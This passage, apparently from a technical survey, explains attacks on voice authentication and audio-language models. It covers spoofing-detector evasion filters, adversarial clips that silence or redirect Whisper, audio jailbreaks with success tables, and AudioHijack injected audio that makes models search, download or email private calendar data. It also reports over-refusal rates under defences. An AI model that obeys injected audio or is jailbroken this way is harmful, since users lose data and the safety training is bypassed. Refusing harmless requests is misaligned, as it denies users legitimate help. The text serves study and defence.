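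Their software alters a clone to remove such differences. It adds natural background sound from real recordings and a slight echo, reduces machine noise, and changes the balance between low and high frequencies. Only the last step computes a gradient, using an ordinary speaker verifier to bring the clone closer to the victim's voice. The attacker can prepare the recording without having or querying the bank's detector or a substitute for it.

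In the threat model, the bank prompts for a random sentence, allows only a few seconds to answer, blocks the account after several failures and reveals only whether it accepted the caller. The attacker has about 15 minutes of the victim's speech and can send digital audio into the call or the app. An app may also require the victim's PIN, which the attacker must obtain by deception.

Kassis and Hengartner tested the attack on 14 detectors, five verifiers and two commercial services for automatic speech recognition. They report success rates of up to 99% within six attempts. If the attempts are independent, a rate of 54% per attempt is enough for that. The 99% also applies only to some of the less sophisticated systems, according to University of Waterloo's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?*

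Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals can break voice authentication with 99% success rate* reports much lower success rates against Amazon Connect, a call-centre service, with 10% for one four-second attempt and over 40% in less than thirty seconds. These figures are consistent, since at least one of six independent attempts at 10% each would succeed 47% of the time. Amazon's service had no spoofing detector of its own at the time.

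The choice of recordings favoured the attacker. Kassis and Hengartner listened to a few thousand fakes from the 2019 challenge and kept 474 that sounded convincing. This is reasonable because a real attacker would also discard bad clones, but the results don't describe an average clone. The researchers couldn't test any commercial detector because the vendors they contacted never replied, so it remains unclear how well the attack works on the detectors that banks use.

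Their attack hardly depends on the detector being a neural network. A Gaussian mixture detector trained on the same recordings could learn the same misleading differences, though the study of 14 detectors did not test this. Work on black-box attacks has continued, for example with *Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)* (2025), which targets both verifiers and detectors.

### Two filters with different targets

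Most gradient attacks compute a new change for every recording. *Malafide* (Panariello, Ge and colleagues, 2023) instead computes one short filter for each synthesiser or voice converter. The attacker can prepare the filter in advance and apply it to any sentence in any voice during a call.

Filtering uses the echo formula, with the attacker choosing the strengths of the echoes. If $s_i$ are fake recordings from one program, $m$ is the filter and $*$ stands for the echo formula, the attacker looks for

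$$\max_m\;\sum_i D(s_i*m)$$

A filter with 257 coefficients covers 16 milliseconds of sound. An unfiltered copy of the speech always remains at the centre, which helps preserve the voice. The attack assumes that the fake already fools the verifier and only has to be altered to fool the detector.

One filter, for example, weakened the sound near 450, 900, 1,300, 4,000 and 8,000 hertz, probably because the detector found most of that synthesiser's artefacts there.

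| Detector | No filter | Filter computed on the same detector | Filter computed on another detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | 3.3% | 22.0% | 23.9% |
| AASIST | 0.7% | 13.9% | 2.4% |
| Detector built on wav2vec 2.0 | 1.0% | 12.3% | 3.6% |

Each equal error rate in the last two columns is the highest among seven filter lengths. An attacker who can't measure the results wouldn't know which length to choose, so these figures somewhat overstate the attack's success. Transfer also depends heavily on the pair of detectors. For example, filters computed on the wav2vec detector made fakes easier for AASIST to catch.

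Panariello and colleagues then combined each detector with a verifier and used filters of 257 coefficients. The error rate of the complete system rose from 1.2% to 11.2% with AASIST, but only from 1.5% to 1.6% with the wav2vec detector. The researchers think fooling this more complex detector takes so much distortion that the verifier no longer recognises the victim. Longer filters caused the same problem and added audible echo. In these cases the verifier can reject speech that fools the detector, so the combined system is safer than the detector's own error rate suggests.

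Todisco, Panariello and colleagues (2024), in *Malacopula*, designed a filter for the verifier instead. It needs a target speaker as well as a particular synthesiser, and it is non-linear:

$$y=\sum_{k=1}^{K}x^k*c_k$$

Each $c_k$ is a short filter, and $x^k$ is the recording with every sample raised to the power $k$. An ordinary filter can only strengthen or weaken frequencies already present. Malacopula has more ways to change a voice because raising samples to a power can also create new frequencies, as the microphone does in DolphinAttack. For example, squaring a 500-hertz tone creates one at 1,000 hertz. The software adjusts the filters until the fake's embedding is close to the victim's.

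Todisco and colleagues computed the filters on one verifier, used a second to select the best version, and tested on a third. The filtered fakes were more successful against all three, especially the first. But their speech quality, measured automatically, fell from typically 3 to 4 out of 5 to between 1 and 2. AASIST also detected almost all of them more easily than the unfiltered fakes. This detection result comes from very clean recordings, and Todisco and colleagues point out that the distortion resembles ordinary background noise, which could hide it on a real telephone line.

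ASVspoof 5 included both filters, and one attack combined them. The weakest voice converter in the evaluation fooled the organisers' verifier more often after Malacopula had altered its output.

### Stronger detectors and combined systems

The simplest defense is to train the detector on attacks. *Defense against adversarial attacks on spoofing countermeasures of ASV* (2020) proposes this for two detectors from the 2019 challenge, along with a filter that smooths the detector's input. Smoothing replaces each value with one closer to its neighbours. For example, averaging 4.1, 5.0 and 4.1 reduces the middle value to 4.4.

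Both methods rely on the assumption that the attacker makes small changes that the developer can anticipate. The 2023 attack breaks this assumption because a natural pause or an echo is not a small, random-looking disturbance. Kassis and Hengartner found that defences against adversarial audio did little to stop it. Combining some defences designed for their attack made it less successful but didn't prevent it.

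Developers can also train the verifier and detector together. One of the ASVspoof 5 baselines combines two separate scores, while another computes a single embedding and a single score for both tasks. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) optimises the two parts jointly on the ASVspoof 5 data. Joint training makes sense because it optimises for the decision the bank needs, but it also gives a white-box attacker a single score to raise. It doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar fakes either, because the training recordings still have to resemble what the attacker will use.

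### Prompts and signs of life

Asking the speaker for a random sentence stops simple replay, but it stops synthetic speech only if the attacker can't generate the sentence within the time limit. The 2023 attack took about four seconds on average to prepare a recording, so a shorter limit would help only if genuine customers could answer faster than the attacker's computer.

Liveness checks look for physical signs that a person is speaking. *Continuous Authentication for Voice Assistants* (Feng, Fawaz and Shin, 2017) describes a device, built into glasses, earphones or necklaces, that measures vibrations on the wearer's body. The assistant obeys a command only if the vibrations match the sound at its microphone, so an attacker with a perfect clone of the owner's voice would still need to make the owner's body vibrate. Feng and colleagues report that the device stopped replayed, distorted and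 impersonated commands.

Other checks detect puffs of breath or track mouth movements, and *A Continuous Liveness Detection for Voice Authentication on Smart Devices* (2021) cites some that use heartbeats or radio waves. These checks generally assume that the attacker can't tamper with the sensor, which is plausible for a smart speaker in the owner's home but much less so for a banking app on the attacker's own phone. There, the attacker may be able to replace the sensor's signal as well as the sound. The checks can also be sensitive to the type of device and the position of the microphone, and a bank that receives only an ordinary telephone call has no additional sensor data.

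### Watermarks

In watermarking, a company that offers voice cloning adds a faint pattern to everything its system produces, and anyone with the right software can check for it. Unlike a detector, this software doesn't depend on predicting which artefacts the next generator will leave.

A basic watermark works like the aligned changes in adversarial audio. Suppose the generator raises or lowers each sample by 0.001 according to a secret list of random signs. The checker multiplies each sample by its sign and adds the results. Ten seconds of speech at 16 kHz contain 160,000 samples, so the watermark adds 160 to the total. If the speech has a typical amplitude of 0.1, its contribution varies around zero with a standard deviation of $0.1\times\sqrt{160{,}000}=40$. A watermarked recording scores about four standard deviations above an unmarked one, even though the watermark is a hundred times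 weaker than the speech.

The checker has to line up the signs with the right samples. Compression or a noisy telephone line can weaken the pattern, and an attacker may try to remove it by resynthesising the speech. Practical watermarks therefore need to be more robust than this example.

Even a watermark that nobody can remove protects only against people who use a generator that adds one. An attacker who runs an open cloning system can delete the step that adds the mark, and a replayed recording of the victim never had one. A watermark is good evidence that speech is synthetic, but a bank can't treat its absence as evidence that the caller is genuine.

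## Speech models that follow instructions (2022–2026)

A spoofing detector returns a score and an ordinary speech recogniser returns a transcript, whatever the recording contains. In 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, which can transcribe speech in many languages or translate it into English, depending on which task the application selects. An attacker can therefore try to change which task the model performs, as well as which words it outputs.

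### Whisper's special tokens

Whisper has an encoder, which turns the recording into features, and a decoder, which produces the text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and each new one depends on the sound and on the tokens before it. The vocabulary also contains special tokens that don't stand for any word. The application begins the output with a few of these, which mark the start and specify the language and the task. The decoder then continues until it produces a special token that marks the end of the text.

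Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, looked for a sound that makes the decoder produce the end token first, so that the transcript is empty. If $x_j$ are recordings of speech and $s$ is a short piece of audio placed in front of them, the search is for

$$\max_s\;\prod_j P(\text{end}\mid s\oplus x_j)$$

where $\oplus$ means that one sound follows the other. As in the search over many simulated rooms, a sound that works fairly well with every recording tends to score higher than one that fails with some of them.

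The search follows the model's gradients, as the attack on DeepSpeech did, but the attacker has to run it only once. It produces 0.64 seconds of quiet audio, which probably sounds like static, and the attacker can put this clip in front of any speech.

Raina and colleagues computed a separate segment for each of eight Whisper models with 39 million to 769 million parameters. On new audiobook recordings, the segments silenced the models in 97.8% to 99.7% of cases, while random noise of the same length had no effect. The attack failed mostly on long recordings, and even then it removed much of the text. With one of the largest models, the average transcript in failed cases shrank from 43 words to 25. The same segments silenced the models in over 92% of cases on lectures, BBC broadcasts and a collection of short read sentences.

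The segments transferred less reliably to translation. One computed for the smallest multilingual model as it transcribed English also made that model output nothing at least 94% of the time when it translated French, German, Russian or Korean. But for the 769-million-parameter model, the rate was 51% for German and 11% for French.

Transfer between models is harder still. Raina and colleagues concluded that a segment is unlikely to work on a model that was not part of the search, because each model associates a different sound with the end token. They could make one segment work on several models by including all of them in the search. An attacker may not need transfer, because OpenAI has published the Whisper models and many services run them. Services could defend against the attack by transcribing everything with several different models, but this would be expensive.

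Raina and Gales (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, used the same approach to make a Whisper model translate when the application had told it to transcribe. They tested three segments on French speech:

| Segment | Length | Largest sample value | Output in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.64 seconds | 0.02 | 43% |
| Medium | 0.64 seconds | 0.2 | 62% |
| Strong | 5.12 seconds | 2.0 | 98% |

The model almost always either translated a recording entirely or transcribed it as usual. With the strong segment, the French translations were about as good as those the model produces in its translation mode, while the German and Russian ones were clearly worse. But audio software usually stores samples as values between −1 and 1, so a limit of 2.0 is practically no limit, and people would notice five seconds of loud noise. Raina and Gales tested only the 769-million-parameter model, because smaller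 ones translate too poorly, so their results don't show whether this attack transfers between model sizes.

Silencing is the more useful of the two attacks. It could hide hate speech from an automated moderator or protect a private conversation from automated transcription. An unexpected translation, by contrast, would be obvious to anyone who looked at the transcript.

Older recognisers have no equivalent of the end token. A recogniser based on hidden Markov models must account for every frame, and one trained with connectionist temporal classification outputs a symbol at every time step. Carlini and Wagner could silence DeepSpeech too, but only by altering the whole recording. Whisper's decoder can end the transcript with one token, so half a second of sound is enough to silence it.

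### From sound to an answer

An audio-language model accepts far more than two tasks, because its user can ask for anything in ordinary language. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, describe how such models developed. Early ones were chains of three separate systems: a speech recogniser, a language model for text and a speech synthesiser. The language model received only the transcript, without the speaker's tone or any background sounds, and each system added a delay. Newer models process the sound directly:

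1. An audio encoder turns the recording into a sequence of feature vectors.
2. An adapter, often a small neural network, converts these into vectors of the kind the language model uses for text.
3. The language model receives them together with the vectors for any written text, and produces an answer token by token.
4. If the model can speak, it also produces audio tokens, which a synthesiser turns into a voice.

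Some models replace the adapter with a fixed list of audio tokens, similar to the codes in VALL-E, and add these tokens to the language model's vocabulary.

All these designs put the developer's rules, the user's request and the recording in one sequence. Markers can show where the recording begins and ends, but not whether the model should obey the words in it. In a voice chat, the user's instructions are also audio. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a meeting in which somebody says "send everyone the budget". A person would know the speaker was addressing a colleague, but the model has to infer this from context, and its training may not have covered such a case.

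Safety training has a related weakness. Much of the training that teaches language models to refuse harmful requests uses typed text, and a spoken request reaches the model as different vectors from the same request typed. As a simplified example, suppose a model refuses whenever a certain number computed from the request exceeds 1. The typed request gives 1.5 and a clear recording of it gives 1.2, so the model refuses both. If a strong accent lowers the number to 0.9, the model answers. Training the adapter to preserve what the speaker said doesn't guarantee that it also preserves this number.

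### Four kinds of audio jailbreak

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce content it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. The attacker is the user, so he controls the whole input and doesn't have to hide the attack from anyone in the room. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the published attacks by the stage at which the attacker intervenes.

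| Class | What the attacker changes | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | The words, for example by placing the request in a story or among harmless questions | A voice, or a speech synthesiser |
| Acoustic | The delivery, such as accent, emotion, apparent age or language | A speech synthesiser, and usually several attempts |
| Signal | The waveform, through ordinary audio effects or optimised noise | Editing software for effects, and usually access to a model for optimised noise |
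| Embedding | The audio tokens or the encoder's output | Access to at least part of the model |

Semantic attacks are text jailbreaks read aloud, and they require no signal processing. Optimised noise is adversarial audio with a new goal. Acoustic attacks have less in common with the older attacks on speech recognisers, because the speech is clear and the model may understand every word, but the attack changes whether it refuses.

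The survey part of the paper cites several findings on how delivery affects attacks. In one study, moderate emotion led to more harmful answers than strong emotion did. In another, attacks worked better with synthetic non-native accents than with native ones. The accent finding also raises a question of fairness, because a model whose safety training works best for one accent may treat honest users differently depending on how they speak.

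### A test of ten open models

Earlier researchers had tested their attacks on different models with different requests, so nobody could compare the results. Feng and colleagues ran five attacks against the same ten open models, which have 3 to 30 billion parameters. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless written requests from a standard collection, turned them into speech with a synthesiser, and gave the models only the audio. Another language model judged the answers, and its judgements agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample.

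For the acoustic and signal attacks, they made 20 versions of each request and counted the attack as a success if any version worked. They then repeated all the tests with two defences. The first, a guard, was a separate classifier based on Whisper that blocked suspicious recordings before they reached the model. The second was a written instruction telling the model to refuse harmful spoken requests.

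| | No defence | Guard | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, spoken plainly | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Semantic: openly worded jailbreak | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Semantic: story or role | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Semantic: hidden among harmless material | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Acoustic, 20 versions | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Signal effects, 20 versions | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
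| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

The first row suggests that the models' safety training works fairly well on clear, neutral speech. Two models answered none of the plainly spoken harmful requests, while the worst answered 22%. Feng and colleagues did not include typed versions of the requests, so their experiment can't show how much of the remaining failure is due to sound.

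The acoustic attack has the highest success rate, but it gets 20 attempts, while the semantic attacks get one. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 3% per attempt would produce the same overall rate. Feng and colleagues also translated many of the versions into other languages, including Korean, Russian and Italian, and a model may be less cautious in these languages even when the request is typed. The successful versions were spread over many languages, accents and emotions, so no single voice explains the result, but the study doesn't separate the effect of language from that of delivery.

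Attack success rates varied widely between models. Placing the request in a story worked 86% of the time on Voxtral-Small, a model from the French company Mistral, and 5% of the time on Nvidia's Audio Flamingo 3. The small model MOSS-Audio-4B resisted nearly every attack, but it also refused 56% of the harmless requests without any added defence. A tendency to refuse doesn't fully explain the differences, because DeSTA2.5-Audio was nearly as hard to jailbreak and refused only 18% of the harmless requests.

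The guard almost eliminated openly worded jailbreaks but hardly affected the acoustic attack, much as detectors of synthetic speech often miss unfamiliar generators. The written instruction worked much better against acoustic and signal attacks, but it also made the models refuse many more harmless requests. Of the 200 harmless requests, the number that all ten models answered fell from 23 without a defence to two with the instruction. Some of these requests touch on subjects such as drugs or fraud, so the models would probably refuse everyday questions less often than the table suggests.

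The instruction also didn't help every model. On Voxtral-Small, the success rate for requests hidden among harmless material rose from 39% to 50%. With 100 requests, a difference of this size could be due to chance, but it is a reason to test a defence on each model separately.

Feng and colleagues also measured delay. Preparing, answering and judging a plain request took 3.3 seconds, a story 11.9 seconds, and the 20 acoustic versions 74.8 seconds. They therefore consider the story the most practical attack. That is true for an attacker who wants thousands of answers, but 75 seconds is no obstacle to one who wants a single answer. The 20 queries are probably a bigger problem for that attacker than the delay, because a company can notice a user who keeps repeating the same refused request in different voices.

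The defences added little delay. The guard took 0.14 seconds per request, but it shortened the average wait for a refusal because the language model didn't answer requests the guard had blocked. The written instruction sped up answers mainly by shortening them.

The study used synthetic speech that was never played through a loudspeaker, and its ten models are smaller than the leading commercial ones. The paper also lists defences it didn't test. Some add noise to the recording to disrupt optimised attacks, some shift the model's internal state towards refusal, and others retrain the model on attacks.

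### Where one attack acts inside Qwen2-Audio

Feng and colleagues did not test optimised noise. *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined an attack that uses it, AdvWave-P, on Alibaba's open model Qwen2-Audio. The attack adds faint noise, optimised with full access to the model, to a spoken harmful request.

The model answered 0.8% of 520 harmful requests without the noise and 76.7% with it, according to the automatic judge. A comparison with human labels suggests that the judge missed some successful attacks and that the true rate with the noise is between 83% and 95%. The spoken words were the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that refusal can depend on details of the sound unrelated to its meaning.

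If the attack depended on one range of frequencies, a filter could remove it. To test this, Chen, Kim and colleagues divided the noise into eight frequency bands and removed one at a time. The amount of energy in each band predicted almost perfectly how much removing it weakened the attack. Removing the highest band reduced the success rate from 76.7% to 5.4%, but the bands followed the mel scale, so the high ones were much wider and contained more of the noise's energy. The drop may therefore reflect the amount of energy removed rather than its frequency.

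The researchers then redrew the bands so that each held the same energy. Removing any one of them reduced success to between 7% and 16%. In a test on 50 requests, the attack worked 80% of the time with all eight of the original bands and 28% of the time with seven. The attack therefore seems to depend on most of its spectrum at once. With 16 equal-energy bands, removing a narrow one just below 8,000 hertz reduced success to 10%, but the researchers had no suitable comparison to show whether the band's position mattered.

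Turning down all of the noise slightly had almost no effect, so the attack tolerates a small loss of volume much better than a missing band. Its sensitivity to missing bands is of limited use to a defender, because an attacker who expected a filter could probably compute noise that avoids the filtered frequencies. In a small trial with 20 requests, new noise computed to use only a random half of its time and frequency components still succeeded 86% of the time on average. The researchers also removed frequencies only from the noise, while a real filter would have to remove them from the speech as well.

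They also looked for the layers where the attack acts. Removing a band changes the model's internal representation of the recording, and bands that caused larger changes tended to be more necessary to the attack. This association was stronger in the later layers of the language model, but it doesn't prove that the attack acts there. A more direct test copied internal values from a successful attack into a failed one, one layer at a time. Copying them at the point where the sound enters the language model restored the jailbreak in most cases, but copying them in layers 18 to 30 never did. Earlier layers had already processed the altered sound by then, so the test could not detect an effect that builds up gradually. It also used only 12 requests.

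Noise computed for Qwen2-Audio did not transfer to LLaMA-Omni, another open model, or vice versa. Even without noise, LLaMA-Omni answered 41% of the harmful requests.

### Prompt injection, where the user is the victim

In prompt injection, a third party tries to make the model do something its user didn't ask for. For example, the user might ask for a summary of a video whose soundtrack the attacker has altered. The attacker's audio could also come from another participant in an online meeting, or from a voice message that a software agent opens automatically. In principle it could come from a loudspeaker in the room, and the user wouldn't hear ultrasonic commands like those of DolphinAttack.

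An attacker could record a spoken instruction, but the user would probably hear it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2023) had earlier hidden instructions in altered sounds, but they tested only a few cases on two models, and people could hear the changes. Chen, Wang and colleagues wanted an attack that works whatever the user asks and that the user doesn't notice. They assume the attacker can alter the recording but can't see or change the user's instruction. They also assume the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, which is realistic for the many models that companies publish.

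The AudioHijack attack makes the model begin its answer with a sentence the attacker chose. A language model builds on what it has already produced, so if the answer begins by announcing a web search, the model tends to carry out the search as if the user had requested it. The attack therefore also works on models that normally don't obey spoken instructions.

Adversarial noise computed for one instruction often failed when the user gave a different one. Chen, Wang and colleagues traced this to attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier part of the input contributes to the next token. In failed attempts, more of the weight went to the user's instruction and less to the recording. They computed the noise over 100 sample instructions and rewarded noise that drew attention to the recording. On one model, this raised the success rate on new instructions to more than 77%, from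 between 18% and 65%, depending on the goal, for noise computed for a single instruction.

To hide the change, the software alters the recording with short filters that imitate the echo of a room, instead of adding noise.

The researchers tested 13 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The goals included making the model claim that the recording was empty, refuse to help, state a falsehood, give the user a malicious link or adopt a strange persona. The researchers paired each altered recording with 100 instructions not used in the search. The average success rate for these goals was between 84% and 94%. SpeechGPT was the main exception, at 15% to 42%. It represents all sound with only 1,000 different tokens, which probably leaves an attacker too few ways to make a small, precise change. Some models stated the attacker's falsehood and then corrected it in the same answer.

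The attack can work when only part of a long recording is altered. Altering 15 seconds of a one-minute clip worked 97% of the time on the smallest model, and altering 15 seconds of a ten-minute clip worked 58% of the time. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised this to 89%. Computing a 15-second alteration took between half an hour and just under two hours on two graphics cards.

The claim that users can't perceive the change is less well supported. Chen, Wang and colleagues report that the altered speech was more than 800 times as powerful as the difference between it and the original, but they added echo to the original before making this comparison. The figure therefore leaves out the echo, which people may notice. The researchers used automatic measures of quality and no human listeners. Echo is common in real recordings, so listeners may not find it suspicious, but a listening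 test is needed to check this.

### When the model can use tools

A false answer harms only a user who believes it, but a model that can use tools (other software it can call) may act before the user has read anything. Chen, Wang and colleagues gave three models four tools for searching the web, downloading a file, listing calendar entries and sending an email. The table shows how often the altered recordings made a model carry out the whole action correctly when the injected sentence was in ordinary language.

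| Model | Web search | File download | Calendar entries sent by email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox-v5 | 100% | 86% | 95% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 91% | 78% | 83% |
| Voxtral-Mini | 91% | 89% | 59% |

The attack in the last column requires two actions, the second of which uses the result of the first. It is also the most damaging, because the user's private data leaves the device. It succeeded least often on Voxtral-Mini, in many cases because the model asked the user for confirmation before sending the email. For the first two actions, injecting the command in the structured format that tools expect usually worked even better than using ordinary language.

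The researchers then sent altered recordings to three models that Microsoft and Mistral offer as online services. For two of these, they had computed the attack on an open version of the same model. The recordings triggered tool misuse 58% of the time on Microsoft's model and 65% on Mistral's smaller one. The third model, the larger Voxtral-Small, shares an audio encoder with the smaller Mistral model but has a different language model. There, the recordings triggered tool misuse 41% of the time, though only 14% delivered an exact malicious link.

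These rates count only recordings that had already worked on the local model, so a newly computed recording would succeed somewhat less often. As in the transfer between Whisper and its fine-tuned copies, the attacker had a model closely related to the target, so the result does not show that the attack works on unrelated models. Chen, Wang and colleagues describe transfer between model families as insufficient. They did not test phones, smart speakers or complete applications. They reported the weaknesses to both companies.

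Unlike the hidden commands of 2015, AudioHijack doesn't rely on a weakness in the microphone or feature extraction. It can do more harm when the model has more tools to use.

### Defences against injected sound

No one had built a defence for this attack, so Chen, Wang and colleagues tested adapted versions of existing ones. Warning the model about prompt injection and giving it examples lowered the attack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most of the attacker's goals. Asking the model to check whether its answer matched the user's request caught 28% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal answers. This check almost never caught attacks that made the model refuse or claim to hear nothing, since such answers look like ordinary failures.

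Methods that distort the recording and check whether the model's output changes also worked poorly, and the best had an equal error rate of 21%. One reason may be that the attack uses filters that resemble echo, while these methods were designed for faint added noise.

The most successful detector used the model's attention weights, which are unusually high for the recording when the model has been hijacked. A simple classifier trained on these weights detected 93% of the attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. When the researchers recomputed the attack to draw less attention, the detector found only 69%, while the attack's success rate fell by at most 10 percentage points. The detector also needs access to the attention weights, which developers who rent the model usually don't have.

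A simpler safeguard, suggested by Voxtral-Mini's requests for confirmation, is for the application itself to ask the user to confirm risky actions. The same safeguard can be used against hidden commands to voice assistants, but it would not stop false answers or malicious links.

### Speaker verification by a language model

A bank could also use an audio-language model as its speaker verifier. Kamel and colleagues describe systems that connect a pretrained audio encoder to a language model through an adapter. Such a system receives a written question, such as whether two recordings come from the same person, and answers in words instead of comparing a score with a threshold. One question can cover both the caller's identity and whether she said the right sentence.

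General-purpose models were at first worse at speaker verification than specialised systems such as ECAPA. Training them on pairs of voices that are hard to tell apart has since closed much of the gap, and they now match or outperform conventional systems on some short recordings.

Kamel and colleagues propose two new risks for these verifiers but don't report an experiment on either. One is prompt injection, where instructions in the caller's recording change the model's judgement. AudioHijack demonstrates this kind of attack on general-purpose models with a similar structure, but not on a verifier. A verifier might be easier to attack because the bank's question stays the same and the attacker needs only a "yes". But the attacker would need the bank's model or a closely related one, and training a model to compare voices may change how it responds to spoken instructions.

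The other proposed risk is a jailbreak through synthetic speech. The experiments on open models show that such jailbreaks exist, but they matter less for a verifier that can only accept or reject a caller than for a model that then discusses the account with the customer.

A bank could require a conventional verifier to accept the voice as well. An injected instruction would not raise that verifier's score, so the attacker would also need speech that sounds like the customer's, which a voice clone can provide.
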